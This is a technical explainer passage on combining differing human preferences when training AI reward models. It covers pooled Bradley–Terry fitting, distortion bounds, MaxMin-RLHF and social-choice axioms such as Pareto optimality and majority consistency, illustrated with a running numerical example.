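Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the majority report weights of (1, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.1), the average becomes (0.64, 0.36), and A beats C by 2.56 to 2.5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one user at random and follows that user's weights. Here, both groups would do worse under that rule than with C, which gives each group 2.5. The majority would get 2.32 on average and the minority 1.68.

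### Pooling everyone's comparisons

Developers rarely know each user's weights. They usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model, which may not recover the average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response wins against another. This holds when data are unlimited, all pairs are equally common and the reward's form is unrestricted.

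If the users in our example choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, C wins 57 per cent of its comparisons, A 54 per cent and B 39 per cent. The pooled reward ranks C first, as the average weights do. If everybody's weights double, all the average utilities double too, so C is still best on average. But people then choose their favourites more consistently, and A wins 57 per cent of its comparisons and C 54 per cent, so the pooled reward ranks A first.

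The logistic curve causes this change. Once someone prefers a response by a few points, a stronger preference hardly raises the probability that they choose it. The minority prefer C to A by much more than the majority prefer A to C, but when everyone chooses consistently, the comparisons mostly show how many people are on each side.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' comparisons removes information that matters enormously to a minority and only slightly inconveniences the rest. The pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if individual differences from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. In general, though, anonymous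 comparisons don't contain enough information to recover that ranking.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can be. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, for the population where the method does worst. Every user's utility lies between 0 and 1, and a number s sets how consistently people choose. If each user gives one comparison, every method's distortion is at least

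(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

When s is 5, this is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method gets only 40 per cent of the highest achievable average utility. RLHF's distortion is at least about s when the policy can move freely away from its starting model, and can grow exponentially with s when that movement is restricted. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in direct comparisons, and its distortion stays close to the lower bound in both cases.

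These worst cases allow users to have any utilities. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) found that when utilities are linear, voting rules can have worst-case bounds that depend only on the number of scores, not on the number of users or responses. A developer with enough comparisons from each identified user can also estimate each person's weights and average the estimates, instead of pooling everyone's comparisons.

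### A divided population or a non-linear user?

If the users in the example always choose the response they value more, they split 60–40 on every pair. No shared reward can then predict more than 60 per cent of their choices, even though each user's own weights predict all of that user's choices. Poor predictions from shared weights are therefore not evidence that individuals have non-linear preferences.

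Felix has a different problem because he judges a response by its lower score. When C scores (1.8, 1.8), it is his favourite, but no non-negative weights select it. Giving each user their own weights would therefore get the linear users their favourites but wouldn't help Felix. We can distinguish the two problems only by testing each person's choices separately.

### Protecting the worst-off group

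*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an impossibility result for training on a single reward. It proves a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a particular group, judged by that group's own reward. The bound increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls.

The theorem shows that a pooled reward gives distinctive groups a worse policy than their own best one. That is a demanding standard, because any shared policy must fall short of it for at least one of two groups with different favourites. In our example, no single response gives both groups 3.6, however the developer combines their rewards.

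Their remedy first sorts users into groups. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. It then trains a single policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and improving the policy for that group.

To test a single reward model, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups with conflicting preferences and varied their sizes.

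| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at a ratio of 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than guessing. A single-reward policy trained on the 10:1 data beat the original model 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The MaxMin policy's win rates were 57.5 and 60 per cent. But it seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-reward policy trained on the 1:1 data, which won 56 and 52 per cent of the time. GPT-4 judged these contests, on only 50 prompts.

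In our example, the MaxMin rule picks C, because the worst-off group gets 2.5 from C and 0.4 from A or B. It would still pick C if the minority were only 10 per cent of users, while the average weights would switch to A. The rule ignores group size, so a very small group can determine what everyone gets.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the MaxMin policy is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the groups' rewards. These weights make the best achievable total as low as possible. In our example, they count the two groups equally, which gives shared weights of (0.5, 0.5) and selects C. So for linear users, MaxMin still produces one shared weight vector, but it chooses how much each group counts. MPO finds the group weights by mixing policies already trained for each reward, so it needs no further reinforcement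 learning.

MaxMin is even more sensitive than averaging to how we compare people's utilities. Subtracting 3 from the majority's utility for every response changes neither their choices nor which response has the highest average utility. But the majority now get −0.5 from C and 0.6 from A, so among the three responses MaxMin picks A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only weighted averages give the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data. Wang and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale before taking the minimum, but choosing that scale is a decision about how to compare the groups.

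### What a linear reward can guarantee

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, avoids comparing utilities by asking only how people rank the options. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied it to reward models. In their model, which they call *linear social choice*, every user ranks responses by a personal weighted sum, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum. They ask whether a rule satisfies two main axioms:

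- *Pareto optimality*: if every user prefers one response to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and some weights can produce that ranking, the rule returns it.

Averaging the weights always satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response with higher utility for everyone also has higher average utility. Pooled fitting can violate it. Suppose again that our users always choose the response they value more. A then wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 per cent and B wins 40 per cent, so the fitted reward puts C halfway between A and B. Because C's scores add up to 5, while A's and B's each add up to 4, a weighted sum can put C halfway only if its two weights add up to zero. The best fit is about (0.07, −0.07).

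The second weight is negative, although every user's second weight is positive. Suppose there is also a response D with scores (4, 0.1), which everybody prefers to A. Refitting the reward to all four responses gives weights of about (0.08, −0.04), which rank A above D. The majority ranks the responses D, A, C, B, and their own weights produce that ranking, so the refitted reward also violates majority consistency.

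Ge and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Fitting a linear reward by minimising any of a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one, violates both axioms for some sets of responses and users. A rule based only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can satisfy majority consistency, but no such rule always satisfies Pareto optimality when the output must be linear.

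They also found a rule that satisfies both. It counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some weight vector can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most wins. The rule relies on every user's ranking being linear, which we have assumed here.

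Pooled fitting still has this problem when the rewards are more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks can also violate Pareto optimality. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a violation means that one response gets a higher reward than another that is better on every principle.

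With better data, a fitted linear reward can satisfy Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that it does if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, provided at least two voters have different weights. In our example, the comparisons among A, B and C mostly trade one score against the other, so we learn little from them about whether more of the second score is good in itself. But even with ideal data, majority consistency can fail.

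### Relaxing the linear model

In October 2026, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, asked how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They no longer assume that users are linear. They give each response its own correction, called *slack*:

reward = w·φ(x, y) + ε(x, y)

A linear program then finds weights and corrections that rank every unanimous and majority pair correctly by at least a margin η, while minimizing the total slack, measured as a sum of absolute values. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the program drops enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous one. The resulting reward satisfies both axioms for any set of users and responses.

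For m responses, the total slack is at most η × ⌊m²/4⌋ (with m²/4 rounded down), and some cases need at least half of that. The developer chooses the margin η, so a small total may only reflect a small margin. Slack alone can produce the required ranking within this bound, even with all the weights at zero. Some slack may be necessary even when suitable weights exist, if those weights can't achieve the chosen margin.

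Slack applies only to the responses in the data, so the developer must score a new response with the weights alone, which may break the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second program that also penalises the weights for each pair they fail to rank correctly by the margin. This reduces the violations but can require more slack.

They tested the programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. Five people in each group had ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 groups and represented every statement by 768 numbers. The table gives the percentage of pairs of statements that the weights alone ranked wrongly.

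| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

The programs removed about 92 per cent of the violations, reducing them from 17.51 to 1.39 per cent. But these violations were counted on the same pairs that the programs used to choose the weights. With 768 weights, a method that directly targets these pairs can fit many of them, so the result doesn't show how well the weights would rank new statements.

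Satisfying the axioms also does little to protect a minority. In the example with A, B, C and D, majority consistency requires D to come first, which gives 40 per cent of users a utility of 0.49, when B would have given them 3.6.
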